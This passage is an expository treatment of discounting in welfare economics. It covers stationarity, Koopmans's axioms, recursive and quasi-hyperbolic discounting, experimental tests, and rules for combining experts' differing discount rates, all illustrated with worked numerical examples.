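Another response, taken in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, 2012), is to keep the two non-dictatorship axioms and give up the weighted sum. The paper's rankings count the present generation's welfare only if the future is better off. A sacrifice by a present generation that would remain better off than its successors therefore never counts against a policy. The rankings violate strong Pareto, since a gain for a generation already better off than the future does not count as an improvement.

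## Stationarity and discounted utility

Under Chichilnisky's criterion, a shared run of early dates can reverse the ranking of two streams. For the society that keeps postponing its reform, never reforming is better than reforming at once. With thirty dates at 0.5 in front of both streams, the reform is worth 0.544 and becomes the better choice. Stationarity excludes such reversals. It requires that, for every level k,

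(k, x) ≽ (k, y) exactly when x ≽ y,

where (k, x) is the stream that begins with k and continues with x.

### From one weighting to one discount factor

Suppose a planner averages utility under a single weighting that gives date 0 the weight p₀. The value of (k, x) is then p₀k + T(x), where T(x) is the value of (0, x).

1. By stationarity, T ranks streams in the same order as I.
2. Since x ties with a steady I(x), T gives both the same value. A steady θ that starts at date 1 is worth (1 − p₀)θ, so T(x) = (1 − p₀)I(x).
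3. Write δ for 1 − p₀. Then I(k, x) = (1 − δ)k + δI(x).

The weights from date 1 onwards are therefore the whole sequence of weights multiplied by δ. Since the first weight is 1 − δ, the second is (1 − δ)δ, the third is (1 − δ)δ², and so on, as in discounted utility.

The argument does not assume that all the weight lies on individual dates. If we apply the formula n times, the part of the value that comes from date n onwards has the factor δⁿ, which shrinks to zero when δ is below 1. Stationarity thus removes the tail part of the weighting without any help from monotone continuity, as long as date 0 has some weight. If date 0 has none, δ is 1, no date has any weight, and the weighting is a Banach limit. (A δ of 0 would make all continuations tie, which contradicts 1 ≻ 0.)

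Written for a whole stream, the formula is a recursion:

I(x) = (1 − δ)x₀ + δI(x₁, x₂, …).

A planner can replace everything after today by its constant equivalent and then average that level with today's. Solving for the last term shows how the constant equivalent changes as dates pass:

I(x₁, x₂, …) = I(x) + ((1 − δ)/δ)(I(x) − x₀).

The constant equivalent rises after a date whose utility is below it and falls after a date whose utility is above it. With δ = 0.9, the plan that destroys the forest has a constant equivalent of 0.302 at the start. This climbs to 0.570 over the eight generations that hold back and receive utility 0.1. It then falls while the next eight generations cut at full capacity, reaching 0.1 for the last of them and zero for everyone after that.

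### Koopmans's postulates

This derivation took utility levels as given. The programmes that Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, ranked are sequences of consumption, (c₀, c₁, c₂, …), so the theory has to produce the utility scale as well as the discount factor. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets out the five postulates of 1960:

- Continuity: a small change to a programme changes its value only slightly.
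- Sensitivity: some change in the first outcome alone makes a difference.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of two first outcomes does not depend on what follows them, and the ranking of two continuations does not depend on the first outcome.
- Stationarity.
- Boundedness: there is a best programme and a worst one.

These postulates apply to a utility function that Koopmans assumed to exist, but a 1972 version applies to the preferences themselves. Bastianello and Faro (2020), in *Choquet expected utility across time without lotteries*, base a list of axioms on this version and illustrate stationarity with a job candidate who is indifferent between two universities. One pays 10, 20 and 1 in the first three months, and the other pays 5, 23 and 2. If a new law delays both jobs by a month and makes both universities pay 7 for that month, the candidate should still be indifferent.

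To get a sum of utilities, one needs a stronger form of independence, under which trade-offs between the first two dates do not depend on anything later. Bleichrodt and colleagues show how far this condition goes when combined with stationarity:

1. By stationarity, what holds for dates 0 and 1 also holds for dates 1 and 2, dates 2 and 3, and so on. The ranking of late outcomes also does not depend on early ones.
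2. A theorem by the economist William Gorman extends independence from these overlapping groups to every set of dates. The value of a programme that eventually becomes constant is then a sum of separate values, V₀(c₀) + V₁(c₁) + …, plus a value for the constant part.
3. By stationarity, V₁, V₂, … describe the same trade-offs as V₀, V₁, …, only one date later. Such scales are unique apart from their zero points and a common unit, so each is the one before it multiplied by the same positive number ρ.

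If u stands for V₀, an outcome c at date t contributes ρᵗu(c). Trade-offs between dates give meaning to differences in u. If moving from outcome A to B today exactly makes up for moving from D to C tomorrow, then u(B) − u(A) is ρ times u(D) − u(C).

### Why impatience follows

Nothing so far makes ρ less than 1. Steady programmes do. If an outcome α lasts for ever, what follows the first date is the same programme again, so its value R must satisfy

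R(α) = u(α) + ρR(α).

If ρ were 1, u(α) would be zero for every outcome, which contradicts sensitivity. If ρ is greater than 1, R(α) = u(α)/(1 − ρ), which falls as u(α) rises. For example, if ρ = 2 and a day with cake has utility 1 and a day with bread has utility 0, then cake for T days and bread thereafter is worth 2ᵀ − 1, so more days of cake are always better. But cake for ever is worth −1, which is less than the value of 0 for bread for ever. Bleichrodt and colleagues use this case to show that the other axioms cannot exclude ρ > 1. Monotonicity excludes it, because cake for ever is at least as good as bread on every day.

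The infinite horizon is essential here. With finitely many dates, no programme can equal its own continuation, so ρ can be any positive number. Anchugina (2015), in *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, therefore has to add impatience as a separate axiom in the finite case.

Bastianello and Faro drop both monotonicity and sensitivity. They assume instead that some programme is strictly better than another, and that preferences are continuous under date-by-date convergence of programmes that stay within common bounds. A single day of cake, postponed further and further, converges to no cake at all, so by continuity its value, ρᵗ, must shrink to zero.

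HET Website argues from Koopmans's result that, without discounting, a planner could destroy one generation for minuscule gains that last for ever, so no single generation counts if all count equally. Discounting limits such trades. At δ = 0.99, a perpetual gain must be at least 0.0101 at every later date to make up for a loss of 1 at date 0.

But sensitivity to each generation does not by itself require discounting. The overtaking criterion responds to a loss at any single date, treats all dates alike and is stationary, since adding the same first entry to two streams leaves the difference between their running totals unchanged. But it is neither complete nor continuous. Koopmans's conclusion therefore also depends on completeness and continuity, and someone who rejects discounting can reject one of these rather than sensitivity to each generation.

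### Unbounded utility

Bleichrodt and colleagues prove by contradiction that Koopmans's postulates, when applied to every consumption programme, imply that utility is bounded, even without the postulate that a best and a worst programme exist. Suppose that more consumption is always better, that utility has no upper limit, and that discounted utility ranks all programmes with a finite discounted sum. Some programmes then have an infinite sum, such as those with u(cₜ) above 1/δᵗ at every date.

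By monotonicity, every programme with an infinite sum is better than every programme with a finite one. Koopmans assumed that the values of all programmes fill an interval, so programmes with finite sums must occupy its lower part and those with infinite sums its upper part. Raising the first outcome always improves a programme, so the lower part has no highest value, and slightly reducing one outcome always makes a programme worse, so the upper part has no lowest value. An interval cannot split like this, because the point of division would belong to neither part. So no programme has an infinite sum, and utility must be bounded. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn had found the same flaw in Savage's axioms for expected utility.

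The solution is to rank only programmes that have a constant equivalent and satisfy tail robustness. Tail robustness means that a programme better than a constant β must stay better when β replaces everything from some late date onwards, and a worse one must stay worse. With these conditions, Koopmans's axioms are equivalent to discounted utility on any set of programmes that includes all those that eventually become constant. The discount factor is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit.

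Both conditions concern preferences alone. Earlier repairs decided which programmes to admit by using the discount factor and the utility function, whose existence was supposed to follow from the axioms.

Tail robustness also shows how much growth a given discount factor allows. Suppose consumption grows by 5 per cent per date and utility is the square root of consumption. Utility then grows by about 2.5 per cent per date, so the discounted sum is finite at δ = 0.97 but infinite at δ = 0.98. This limit on growth doesn't matter for bounded streams, because monotonicity can replace tail robustness.

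### Recursive utility

If we keep stationarity but drop the stronger independence condition, the value of a stream is no longer a sum. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, present Koopmans's result for this case. Non-complementarity means that today's outcome matters only through its own utility, and stationarity means that the continuation matters only through its value. For utility streams with constant equivalents, this gives

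I(x) = W(x₀, I(x₁, x₂, …)),

where W, the aggregator, combines the present with the future. Discounted utility is the case W(a, y) = (1 − δ)a + δy. Ranking streams by their lowest entry has the aggregator min(a, y), but it violates stationarity, because a zero in front of a steady 1 and a steady 2 makes them tie. For stationarity, W must strictly increase with the value of the future.

An aggregator can make impatience depend on how well off people are. In 1983 Larry Epstein and Allan Hynes proposed a model whose discrete version ranks streams of positive utility by the sum

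exp(−x₀) + exp(−x₀ − x₁) + exp(−x₀ − x₁ − x₂) + …,

with lower sums better. Near a steady level θ, this rule discounts each further date by the factor exp(−θ), which is 0.905 at θ = 0.1 and 0.819 at θ = 0.2. Better-off people are therefore more impatient.

Economists have practical reasons to want this flexibility. With a constant discount factor and a fixed interest rate, a consumer tries to save or borrow without limit unless the two match. Among households with different discount factors, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital. These are reasons to describe savers in a market differently, but a planner would need an ethical reason to discount the future more heavily when everyone is better off.

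Translation and scale invariance remove most of this freedom, because the weight on date 0 can then depend only on whether date 0 is better or worse than what follows. If the weight is 0.05 when date 0 is better and 0.1 when it is worse, then a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is worth 0.345 and a′ = (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is worth 0.310. The two values sum to well below 1, so this planner dislikes unevenness despite being stationary.

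The aggregator does not always determine the ranking. For example, if W(a, y) = y, every Banach limit satisfies the recursion. The economist Peter Streufert proved that the solution is unique if the effect of replacing a tail with the best or worst available one vanishes as the tail starts later.

### Weaker forms of stationarity

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives the present extra weight. The weights are proportional to 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β between 0 and 1. If β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, a person values 12 units of utility at the next date at 7.98, and so prefers 10 units now. If both options are moved ten dates later, the same person prefers the 12 units, because the weights on the two dates then differ only by a factor of 0.95.

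For a weighting on individual dates, this form follows if stationarity applies only to streams that already share a first entry:

(k, m, x) ≽ (k, m, y) exactly when (k, x) ≽ (k, y).

By the earlier argument, the weights from date 2 onwards are proportional to those from date 1 onwards, while the weight of date 0 is free. Keeping β from exceeding 1 requires a further axiom.

As with exponential discounting, the existing axiom systems differ mainly in how they derive the utility scale. According to Anchugina, Takashi Hayashi (2003) derived it from preferences over lotteries whose prizes are whole streams. José Luis Montiel Olea and Tomasz Strzalecki (2014) used streams without risk and built on the axioms of Bleichrodt and colleagues.

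Anchugina adapts a theorem that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann proved for uncertain events, replacing events with dates and using a separate lottery at each date. If mixing two streams with a third in the same proportions never changes their ranking, the value of a stream is a weighted sum of the expected utilities at each date. With n dates, stationarity means that if two streams start with the same outcome, moving it to the end of both doesn't change their ranking. The weights on dates 2 to n then represent the same preferences as those on dates 1 to n − 1. Because the theorem makes weights unique up to scale, each weight is a constant δ times the previous one.

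If stationarity holds only from some later date, several early dates can each have their own adjustment. Anchugina cites experiments by Chark and colleagues (2015) in which impatience declined over the near future and then stayed constant.

Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2023), in *Decreasing Impatience*, study the general pattern without a particular formula. If f(t) is the weight of date t, impatience is decreasing when the ratio f(t + 1)/f(t) never falls as t grows. Their axiom compares two investments at a fixed interest rate r. Putting half the money in until date t − 1 and half until date t + 1 must be at least as good as putting all of it in until date t. With 100 units and 10 per cent interest, for example, 50 now and 60.5 at date 2 must be at least as good as 110 at date 1. In terms of weights, the axiom requires

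f(t − 1)/(1 + r) + (1 + r)f(t + 1) ≥ 2f(t) for every positive r.

The left side is smallest when its two terms are equal, and it then equals twice the square root of f(t − 1)f(t + 1). The inequality therefore holds for every r exactly when f(t − 1)f(t + 1) is at least f(t)², a condition called decreasing impatience. Constant discounting just meets this condition, and the inequality becomes an equality when the interest rate matches the discount factor.

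Chambers and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition on f, every such pattern is a geometric average of quasi-hyperbolic ones in which the special early phase may last for several dates. So quasi-hyperbolic discounting is more than a convenient approximation, at least among rules that add up weighted utilities. They also note some evidence of people who don't fit the pattern because their impatience increases.

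### Stationarity, consistency and the calendar

Stationarity concerns a single ranking made at one time. It says nothing about whether people stick to their plans. To see the connection, consider three choices between a smaller payment and a larger one a week later:

- Choice A: today, with the smaller payment due today.
- Choice B: today, with the smaller payment due in ten weeks.
- Choice C: ten weeks from now, with the smaller payment due on that day.

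Under stationarity, A and B have the same answer. Under time consistency, B and C do, because they concern the same payments on the same dates. Under calendar independence, A and C do, because the delays are the same and only the date of the decision differs. Any two of these properties therefore imply the third, as Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, points out. (Halevy calls calendar independence "time invariance".)

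Someone can be consistent without being stationary. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the example of a person whose taste for wine depends on the day. This person violates stationarity, but their present and later selves agree about whether to have wine on day 10. The post concludes that consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none. This is a good objection to applying stationarity to outcomes such as wine. It has less force for utility streams, where a day on which wine is especially welcome has a higher entry.

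The best argument for stationarity is that a planner should have the other two properties. Peitler (2023), in *Axiomatizing Preferences over Varying Time Horizons*, derives constant discounting from versions of them for someone with a finite life of at least three periods. Stationarity cannot carry over unchanged to this case, because fewer periods remain as time passes. The derivation assumes only that the person cares about the order of outcomes in at least one case, and it allows a discount factor above 1. Limiting consistency to decisions whose effects are not immediate and adding two smaller conditions gives quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

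A planner with decreasing impatience can remain consistent by giving up calendar independence. The planner fixes a weight for each calendar date, and successors use the same weights for the dates that remain. But then the generation alive when planning began keeps its special weight only because planning began at that time. If each planner instead restarts the weights from their own date, later planners will overturn some of the earlier plans.

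### What experiments can test

Most older experiments compared only choices like A and B. A reversal between them violates stationarity, but researchers often took it as a sign that people would also change their plans. Halevy tested the three properties separately by having the same people choose at different times. *Supplement to "Time Consistency"* (Halevy, 2015) reproduces the instructions. Each line of one list offered a choice between $100 now and a lower or higher payment in a week.

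At least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three quarters of those made stationary choices. Of the inconsistent subjects, about half were stationary. If exactly half were consistent, the shares of all subjects are as follows:

| | Stationary | Not stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Not consistent | 1/4 | 1/4 |

About three subjects in eight are either stationary or consistent but not both, so they must violate calendar independence. Broken plans are usually explained by a fixed bias towards the present, as in quasi-hyperbolic discounting, but this can apply only to the roughly one quarter of subjects who are neither stationary nor consistent. Halevy concludes that the results challenge the view that present bias is the main source of inconsistency. A more ordinary reason may be that circumstances change between sessions, as when someone is short of money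 one week and not the next.

*Be patient when measuring Hyperbolic Discounting* (Janssens, Kramer and Swart, 2017) reports a field experiment that tested the same three properties. In such tests, participants can divide money between two dates instead of making either-or choices. They first divide it between tomorrow and a month later, then between two dates that are also a month apart but two months further away, and they repeat the second division once two months have passed.

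Even a well-designed experiment tests stationarity only together with other assumptions. Stationarity concerns utility, but the payments are in money, and people can borrow, save or expect a payday. Comparing single payments also assumes that the rest of a person's income does not affect the choice. The axiom of Chambers and colleagues has the advantage that a single choice can refute it, whereas a test of decreasing impatience with single dated payments requires at least two choices. But their axiom assumes that people add up weighted payoffs.

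Some axioms cannot be tested by any such experiment. Suppose every payment falls within the next fifty years. Then a planner who uses discounted utility makes the same choices as one who gives half the weight to the tail, as Chichilnisky's criterion allows, because all the options have the same tail. The same holds for any tail weight below 1. Finite experiments can therefore refute stationarity and estimate a discount factor over the dates they cover, but they cannot show that the distant future has no weight of its own. That weight is the biggest difference between discounted utility and its rivals when they are used to value a forest.

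## Evaluating with several discount rates at once

Stationarity leads to a single discount factor but does not determine its value, and economists have never agreed on what it should be. Chambers and Echenique recall a dispute in which Nicholas Stern's review of climate change for the British government used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, while William Nordhaus preferred 3 per cent. A unit of utility a century from now counts for about 0.9 of a unit today at 0.1 per cent, but only about 0.05 at 3 per cent.

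### How far experts disagree

In a survey published in 2001, the economist Martin Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what real interest rate governments should use to discount the costs and benefits of projects against climate change. The mean answer was 3.96 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.94. To see whether the most distinguished economists agreed with one another, Weitzman put the question to 50 of them, including Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. According to Chambers and Echenique, their mean was 4.09 per cent and their standard deviation 3.07, so they agreed no better than the rest.

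These answers reflect more than how the respondents discount utility. A real interest rate also depends on how much richer people expect to become, and Weitzman did not ask for reasons. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2016), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked more than 200 experts about the components separately, including the pure rate of time preference, which is the part that applies to utility streams. The overall rates they recommended averaged 2.27 per cent and ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, a much narrower range than the −3 to 27 per cent that the paper's 2017 version reports for Weitzman's survey. More than three quarters of these experts were comfortable with 2 per cent, so they may find it easier to agree on a rate than their recommendations suggest. A planner who wants to respect their actual views still has to combine them.

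### Averaging the experts

Weitzman's solution was to average the experts' discount functions, which give the present value of a unit at each date. If the experts' rates follow a gamma distribution with the survey's mean and standard deviation, the effective rate falls from 3.96 per cent today to about 1.2 per cent after a century and 0.5 per cent after three centuries. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) explains that people with high discount rates give almost no weight to the distant future, so the average there depends on people with low rates. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) shows that, with finitely many experts, the effective rate eventually approaches the lowest rate in the group.

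Suppose we average the weights (1 − δ)δᵗ of two experts equally, where one has a discount factor δ of 0.9 and the other 0.99. The more impatient expert, with δ = 0.9, contributes 91 per cent of the combined weight at date 0, less than half from date 25 onwards, and 8 per cent at date 50.

Consider a project that lowers utility by 1 today and raises it by 0.05 at every later date, in a society whose utility is otherwise always 0. Its value is −(1 − δ) + 0.05δ, which is −0.055 at δ = 0.9 and 0.0395 at δ = 0.99. The average is −0.00775, so the planner turns the project down. Starting it at date n instead multiplies the experts' values by 0.9ⁿ and 0.99ⁿ. The average is then positive from n = 4 onwards, so the planner approves the same project if it starts four or more dates from now.

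Equal shares are also less neutral than they seem, because they depend on how the experts' valuations are normalised. Weitzman's method omits the factor 1 − δ, so a unit today has the same weight for every expert. The experts then value the project at −0.55 and 3.95, for an average of 1.70. This is equivalent to giving the patient expert a share of ten elevenths under normalised weights. A planner who averages must therefore justify the choice of shares on grounds other than the survey.

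### Why a compromise discount factor fails

A planner who instead picks one discount factor between the two, such as 0.95, will sometimes overrule both experts. The stream (0.892, −1.89, 1, 0, 0, …) has a discounted sum of 0.001 at both δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.99, so both experts prefer it to a steady 0. At δ = 0.95 the sum is −0.001, so the planner prefers the steady 0.

This is an instance of a general conflict between respecting unanimous experts and discounting at a constant rate. If a planner averages utility under a single weighting and never overrules unanimous experts, that weighting must be a mixture of the experts' weightings. For any other weighting, there is a stream that every expert likes and the planner does not. But a mixture of different geometric weightings is not geometric. With equal shares for experts whose discount factors are 0.9 and 0.99, the weight of date 1 is 0.908 times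 that of date 0, and the ratio between successive dates then rises towards 0.99. The planner can therefore discount at a constant rate only by giving one expert the whole weight.

Stéphane Zuber and, in a different setting, Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved much more general versions of this result. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) shows that if people's time preferences differ at all, every Pareto efficient method of combining them is either dictatorial or inconsistent over time. Voting does not help, because it produces intransitive choices. With three voters who have different discount factors, three entries are enough to construct a stream with any desired value for each voter, so majority cycles can easily arise. Jackson and Yariv also asked laboratory subjects to act as social planners. Three quarters showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent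 over time.

One solution is to weaken unanimity. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, require the planner to agree only when every individual in every generation prefers the same policy. Exponential discounting can satisfy this condition. In the example, people alive at date 1 face a loss of 1.89 followed by a gain of 1, which is bad for them at either discount factor. The planner with δ = 0.95 therefore no longer overrules a unanimous view.

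Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, consider people who differ in both utility and patience. Their condition, consensus Pareto, applies only if a policy benefits each person according to everyone's discount rate, not just that person's own. Under this condition, the planner must adopt one member's discount rate. If the planner also treats people symmetrically and responds continuously to their views, the choice follows a generalised median, which includes the median, the highest and the lowest rate as special cases. Which member's rate is chosen depends on everyone else's views, so it would be misleading to call that member a dictator.

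One can also take a geometric average of the discount functions. Chambers and colleagues derive this rule for single dated rewards, partly by requiring that a comparison between two dates depend only on the experts' weights for those dates. For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, it gives a constant discount factor of about 0.944. The rule respects unanimous rankings of single dated rewards but not of streams, since it gives the stream above a negative value.

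### Three rules that respect unanimity

Chambers and Echenique keep unanimity and give up the requirement that the planner's own discounting be exponential. They take the experts' set D of discount factors as given, and assume the following conditions in addition to completeness, transitivity and continuity:

- Unanimity: if x has at least as high a discounted value as y for every δ in D, then x ≽ y, and strictly higher values for every δ imply x ≻ y.
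- Comparability: the ranking is translation and scale invariant.
- Fairness: the ranking is convex, which favours smoothing between generations.

Unanimity ranks some differently timed streams that dominance leaves unranked. For example, everyone with a discount factor below 1 prefers to receive a unit one date earlier, and prefers one unit at date 0 and one at date 2 to two units at date 1.

Together the conditions lead to what Chambers and Echenique call the multi-utilitarian rule, the worst of several averages:

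I(x) = the minimum over μ in Σ of the average discounted value of x under μ.

Each μ assigns shares of the weight to the experts, and Σ is a convex set of such assignments. If a planner thinks the patient expert deserves between 60 and 90 per cent of the weight, the planner values the project at 0.0017, using the 60 per cent share, and accepts it. If the range is 40 to 90 per cent, the value is −0.0172 and the planner rejects it.

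Chambers and Echenique obtain the other two rules as special cases. The utilitarian rule takes a single average. Under the maxmin rule, the value of a stream is the lowest that any expert in some closed subset of D assigns to it. Each rule satisfies a different additional axiom.

| Rule | Unanimity, comparability and fairness | Adding any common stream | Stationary relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
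| Single average | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worst case | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worst of several averages | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |

Invariance to any common stream reduces Σ to a single average. This excludes, for example, a worst-case planner, who uses the lower of the two experts' values. If the status quo is a steady 0, this planner values the project at −0.055 and rejects it. Now suppose that the present generation has 5 and everyone later has 0. Without the project, the lower value is 0.05, from the patient expert. With it, the present generation has 4, everyone later has 0.05, and the lower value rises to 0.0895, so the planner accepts. The worst-case planner thus considers the sacrifice too much to ask of a generation at 0 but reasonable for one at 5, whereas an averaging planner gives the same answer in both cases.

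Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies* illustrates the same concern with a planner who prefers (10, 8, 0, …) to (14, 4, 0, …) because generation 1 is badly off. The example comes from slides by Chambers and Echenique, but none of their three rules allows this preference. The second stream delivers 4 of the 18 units one date earlier, so it is better at every discount factor below 1, and all three rules respect a unanimous ranking.

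Stationary relabelling requires that if x ∼ θ, then every mixture of x with (θ, …, θ, x), the same stream delayed by periods at level θ, is also as good as θ. The worst-case rule satisfies this condition. If the lowest value of x is θ, every expert gives the delayed stream a value of at least θ, and the expert who gives x its lowest value gives the delayed stream exactly θ, so the same is true of every mixture. Averaging over different discount factors violates the condition, because a project that just breaks even today can be worth starting later.

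The proof uses the mixtures because a stream x and its delayed version could each tie with θ under a different weighting. If their mixture also ties, a single weighting must be the worst for both. Dropping that weighting's early dates and rescaling the rest gives another weighting that is also the worst for x. Chambers and Echenique choose an x with only one worst weighting, so the two weightings must be the same, which makes the weights geometric. They also need a technical axiom, compensation, which rules out a date after which the planner stops caring.

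Chambers and Echenique present relabelling as a form of fairness between generations, but Mapping Ignorance is right to treat it mainly as a consistency condition. It restricts stationarity to cases where the added level is θ itself, because any other level, like an added common stream, might smooth one of two streams but not the other.

Suppose the forest is destroyed by n generations of full cutting after n generations of restraint. This plan beats the sustainable 0.25 only if n is between 4 and 14 for the expert with δ = 0.9, and only if n is between 39 and 150 for the patient expert with δ = 0.99. The ranges don't overlap, so a planner who uses the worst-case rule never destroys the forest. A planner who averages the two experts' values, with ten elevenths of the weight on the patient one, destroys it at n = 80, because the plan is then worth 0.284.

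### A cost for each discount factor

A worst-case planner either takes an expert fully seriously or ignores them. Dong-Xuan and Bich allow intermediate degrees of trust. Their variational discounting rule is

I(x) = the minimum over δ in [0, 1) of (1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …) + c(δ),

where the cost c(δ) is zero for the discount factors that the planner trusts most and infinite for those the planner excludes. The cost function is lower semicontinuous, meaning that it never jumps upwards in the limit, and it becomes infinite as δ approaches 1.

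With no cost on either expert, the project is worth −0.055, so the planner rejects it. If the planner trusts the impatient expert less and sets a cost of 0.1 on δ = 0.9, the candidate values are −0.055 + 0.1 = 0.045 for that expert and 0.0395 for the other. The project is worth the smaller of these, 0.0395, so the planner accepts it.

The cost is a fixed amount of utility, so the size of a project matters. If we double the project, the candidates are −0.11 + 0.1 = −0.01 and 0.079, and the planner rejects it. The planner therefore overrides the doubtful expert only when little is at stake. This caution is sensible for a single decision, but it also means that small projects can each pass when they would fail as a package.

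The rule depends on a new axiom about delay. Dong-Xuan and Bich call d an improving sequence from x if x + d ≽ x, and require that

if x + d ≽ x, then x + (0, d) ≽ x.

An improvement must therefore remain an improvement if the planner postpones it by one date. Variational discounting satisfies this axiom because, at each δ, the value of x + (0, d) plus the cost is a weighted average of the corresponding amounts for x and x + d, with weights 1 − δ and δ. If neither amount is below I(x) at any δ, their average isn't either. An averaging planner violates the axiom. For example, the reversed project, in which society gains 1 now and loses 0.05 at every later date, is worth 0.00775 if it starts today but has a negative value if it starts at date 4 or later.

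### Why the delay axiom makes weights geometric

Dong-Xuan and Bich prove that a monotone, continuous, convex and translation-invariant weak order with 1 ≻ 0 and monotone continuity satisfies the delay axiom exactly when it has this form. The general theorem on minima over weightings gives a penalty for every weighting, so the proof only has to show that geometric weightings are enough.

1. Call a weighting p supporting at x if I(y) ≤ I(x) + p(y − x) for every stream y. Supporting weightings exist at every x, and monotone continuity puts all their weight on individual dates. If one of them puts everything on date 0, it is geometric with δ = 0, and we are done.
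2. Otherwise, drop the first date and rescale: s(p) = (p₁, p₂, p₃, …)/(1 − p₀).
3. Suppose x + d ≽ x. By the delay axiom, x + (0, d) ≽ x. Since p is supporting, p cannot give (0, d) a negative value, and so s(p) cannot give d a negative value.
4. For an arbitrary d, let k be the amount by which it changes the constant equivalent, so that I(x + d) = I(x) + k. By translation invariance, x + d − k is exactly as good as x. Step 3 then says that s(p) gives d − k a value of at least zero, so it gives d a value of at least k. This is what it means for s(p) to be supporting at x.
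5. The map s therefore takes the set of supporting weightings into itself. The set is convex and compact in the appropriate topology, and s is continuous, so by the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem some p satisfies s(p) = p.
6. For this p, each weight is 1 − p₀ times the one before. Writing δ for 1 − p₀ gives the weights (1 − δ)δᵗ.

Applying s repeatedly may not converge to a fixed point, so iteration cannot replace the fixed-point theorem. For example, if p is geometric on the even dates and zero on the odd ones, s moves the weights to the odd dates, and applying s again moves them back. The weights alternate forever, but a suitable mixture of the two weightings is geometric, and this mixture is in the set because the set is convex.

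The argument also works for transformations other than a delay of one date. Suppose improvements need only remain improvements when delayed by two dates, perhaps because the dates alternate between summer and winter. The weights must then shrink by a constant factor every two dates, but the planner can weight summers and winters differently.

### How much choices reveal about the costs

Dong-Xuan and Bich write that the cost function is not unique. They extend it to mixtures of geometric weightings and show that any two cost functions for the same ranking have the same lower semicontinuous convex envelope, which is the largest lower semicontinuous convex function that never exceeds either one. Their conclusion can be strengthened when utility levels are unlimited, because the ranking then determines c(δ) at every δ.

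We can find c(0.9), the cost of δ = 0.9, by increasing K in the stream K(0.81, −0.99, 0.01, 0.01, …). The stream's value at any δ is K(δ − 0.9)², which is zero at 0.9 and positive everywhere else. As K grows, the value at every other discount factor becomes too high to give the minimum, and the constant equivalent rises to c(0.9). In the example with a cost of 0.1, the patient expert values the stream at 0.0081K, so the constant equivalent reaches 0.1 by K = 13 and stays there. The streams K(θ², θ² − 2θ, (1 − θ)², (1 − θ)², …) give the cost of any other discount factor θ in the same way.

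Dong-Xuan and Bich show that a planner with this rule respects unanimity among experts exactly when every discount factor outside D has an infinite cost. The same streams show why, because if an outside factor had a finite cost, that cost would cap the planner's value for the factor's test stream, while every expert's value for it would grow without limit. For discount factors inside D, the cost is higher the less confidence the planner has in the experts who recommend them.

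Under scale invariance, the penalty on each discount factor is either zero or infinite, so the ranking again evaluates a stream by its lowest discounted value over a unique closed set of discount factors. Strong Pareto excludes δ = 0, under which only the present would count, from this set. If adding the same stream to both alternatives also never changes their ranking, the set contains a single δ. Chambers and Echenique's basic conditions do not include the delay axiom, so the same invariance gives them an average over several discount factors instead.

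### Mixing the best and the worst case

A planner may find the worst case too gloomy. Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2021), in *An α−MaxMin Axiomatisation of Temporally-Biased Multiple Discounts*, give a fixed share to the best case:

I(x) = α × (highest value of x) + (1 − α) × (lowest value of x).

One approach derives the set of weightings from the planner's own ranking instead of starting with a list of experts. A stream x is robustly at least as good as y if x + z ≽ y + z for every stream z. This robust ranking is usually incomplete, and it amounts to unanimity among a set of weightings. The weights on the near future are geometric under a form of stationarity, which requires that if x is robustly at least as good as a constant stream b, then (b, x), which gives b at the first date and then follows x, lies robustly between the two. If this condition holds only after several initial dates, the weights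 can show a bias towards the present, as in quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

The constant equivalent of any stream lies between the stream's lowest and highest values, but its relative position, and so α, could vary from stream to stream. α is constant under the assumption that optimism never falls when a stream becomes robustly better. For any x and y, adding a large enough constant to x makes it robustly better than y without changing how optimistic the planner is about it. The planner is therefore at least as optimistic about x as about y. Swapping x and y gives the reverse, so the planner is equally optimistic about both.

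The project passes if α is above 0.582. But at α = 0.6, reversing the project also passes, with a value of 0.017. A planner with this α would accept either the project or its reversal, although doing both achieves nothing. A planner with α = 0.4 would reject both.

With two experts and α no higher than one half, the rule gives the lowest weighted average of their valuations when each expert's weight can range from α to 1 − α. With three experts, putting any positive weight α on the most optimistic valuation conflicts with convexity, the preference for smoothing that Chambers and Echenique use to express fairness. Suppose one expert values x at 1 and the other two value it at 0, while a different expert values y at 1 and the others value it at 0. Then x and y are each worth α, but their equal mixture is worth only α/2.

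### Choosing a new discount factor at every date

In all these rules, a discount factor applies to the whole stream. Katsutoshi Wakai's 2008 model of utility smoothing lets it change from date to date. In a simple form, the value of a stream satisfies

I(x) = the minimum over δ between δ₁ and δ₂ of (1 − δ)x₀ + δI(x₁, x₂, …).

As with the earlier stationary planner who dislikes unevenness, today's utility gets less weight when it is better than what follows and more when it is worse. In *On Multiple Discount Rates with Recursive Time-Dependent Orders*, Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2021) derive a recursion of this kind from translation and scale invariance and the condition that comparisons between a tail and a constant tail do not depend on what came before. With limits of 0.9 and 0.99 on the discount factor, a steady gain of 1 starting tomorrow is worth 0.9, and a steady loss of 1 starting tomorrow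 is worth −0.99. If postponed gains count for more than postponed losses, a maximum replaces the minimum. The limits can also rise over time, which gives a form of present bias.

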